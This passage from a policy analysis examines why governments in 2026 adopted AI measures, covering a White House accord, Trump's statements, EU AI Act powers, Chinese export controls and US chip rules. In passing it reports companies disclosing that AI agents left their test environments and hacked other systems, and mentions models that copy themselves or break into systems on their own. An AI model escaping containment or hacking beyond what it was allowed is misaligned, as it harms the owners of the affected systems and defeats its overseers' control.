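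The commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing some staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan. Still, four months from signature to minimum standards is fast compared with the eight years in the treaty example, largely because nobody had to negotiate penalties or inspections. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, that speed has some value, provided the auditors can see the systems that automate research.

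The officials also discussed weaknesses that AI companies had recently found in cryptography. They repeated the government's assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's remarks changed a lot that autumn. On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. At the signing of the accord two weeks later, he said he expected the models to do good, "and when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them." He seems to have been thinking of criminals who use models, whom the FBI can arrest. The FBI has no obvious way to arrest a model that breaks into a bank by itself.

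By early November, Reuters had quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

He had stopped ridiculing the risk and begun to talk about managing it, but his policy changed much less. In May he had shelved an order because he wanted to protect America's lead, and in November he accepted guardrails only if they protected that lead. None of these statements includes a date for superintelligence, so there is no visible sign that the forecasts of November 10 influenced what he said nine days later.

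### Brussels, Beijing and the missing agreement

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

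European legislators had set that August date in the AI Act of 2024, before *AI 2027* was published and before the incidents of 2026. The Act's preamble lists misuse, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models among the dangers of powerful models. The lawmakers had therefore considered something like recursive self-improvement, as one risk in a long list, but they did not estimate when it might happen. In July 2026 the EU also amended the Act to postpone its duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. A government that expected superintelligence in 2027 would probably not have chosen those dates, though most of these duties cover uses such as hiring and credit and are separate from the rules for frontier models.

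The Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act does not apply to a model until it is on the market, after the months when its behavior is most likely to surprise its developers.

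China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology that Chinese developers have already made public is exempt. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry settles the final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk. Like Lutnick's letter, the controls limit who may have a model but not how fast developers may improve it.

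On November 19, the United States added a rule that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely. Of the American measures in this period, this rule is the most likely to slow the development of frontier AI, but it targets Chinese companies. It could lengthen the American lead, which Amodei wanted to use for safety, but it does not require American companies to use the lead that way.

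There was still no joint limit at the end of November, when Amodei and Lifland were arguing about how to get one. The UN's expert panel on AI can assess evidence but can't limit training runs. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The US government's priorities look different. *The AI Prosperity Compact*, from the Commerce Department, begins with productivity, factories and small businesses.

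### What voters objected to

The midterm elections on November 3 gave politicians another possible reason to act. Sacks had already suspected that the companies' talk of pacing was an election ploy. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states on election day, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

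But opponents of the data centers talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Someone can vote against a data center because it is noisy and raises the price of power, even if they think superintelligence is a fantasy. The votes are good evidence that AI companies had become unpopular with people living near their data centers, but not that the public was afraid of losing control of AI.

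People favor caution when pollsters ask about superintelligence directly, as they did in the poll behind the 2025 statement, but hardly any Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem that year. These results are consistent because people can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue. Politicians can ignore a view that most people hold weakly, but may have to respond once an incident or a higher electricity bill makes people hold it strongly.

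### Comparing the reasons

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legal force | Stated reason | Forecast of superintelligence mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on early access to models | June 2 | Voluntary for companies | Cybersecurity, national security, innovation | No |
| US letter to Anthropic | June 12, lifted June 30 | Binding | National security, ways around safeguards | None reported; text unpublished |
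| EU powers over general-purpose models | August 2 | Binding | Misuse, loss of control and other large-scale risks | No date given |
| White House accord | September 29 | Voluntary | Safe training and use of models, no unintended hacking | None reported |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | Government body; force of its instructions unclear | Incidents with models (first action) | None reported |
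| China's export controls | October 16 | Draft, with registration required meanwhile | Preventing misuse | None reported |
| US rule on chips abroad | November 19 | Binding | Chinese companies' access to computing power | None reported |
| Deadlines for the accord | December 3 | Voluntary | Carrying out the accord | None reported |
| EU investigations | Planned for December | Formal proceedings under binding law | Agents that left test environments | None reported |

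Incidents best explain the measures from September onward. The accord has a passage about models that hack, a visa application set off the task force's first action, and the Commission wants to investigate escapes from test environments. The June measures came before the Hugging Face incident became a public issue, so incidents don't explain them. Fear of cyber misuse fits much better, since the NSA's threshold measures hacking and the letter to Anthropic concerned safeguards that users might bypass. Campaigners and companies often discuss biological misuse, but it had little visible influence beyond being one of several items in the accord.

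Incidents and cyber risks put pressure on the American government to act, but rivalry with China limited the form its response could take. The government used binding law to control what foreigners could obtain, and relied on voluntary promises to control what American companies did at home. It cut the preview period from 90 days to 30 to protect the American lead.

The elections are a weaker explanation. They may have influenced the timing of the accord, which came five weeks before the vote, but the government set the deadlines a month after the vote, when a gesture to voters would have been of little use.

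Stated reasons aren't always the real ones. Officials might privately expect superintelligence soon and keep quiet to avoid a panic. If so, they should at least want to know how close each company is to automating its AI research, which is the first thing Chan and colleagues told governments to ask for. None of the American measures clearly requires such a report. The chip rule is consistent with a government that expects superintelligence soon and wants to get there first, but also with one that simply wants to stay ahead in an important industry, so we can't tell from the measures which motive is behind them.

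Forecasts may have had an indirect effect. The executives whose calls for pacing preceded the accord were reacting partly to how fast AI was improving, and some had been forecasting early dates for years. But when their concerns reached an official text, it covered only audits and hacking, not the speed of progress.
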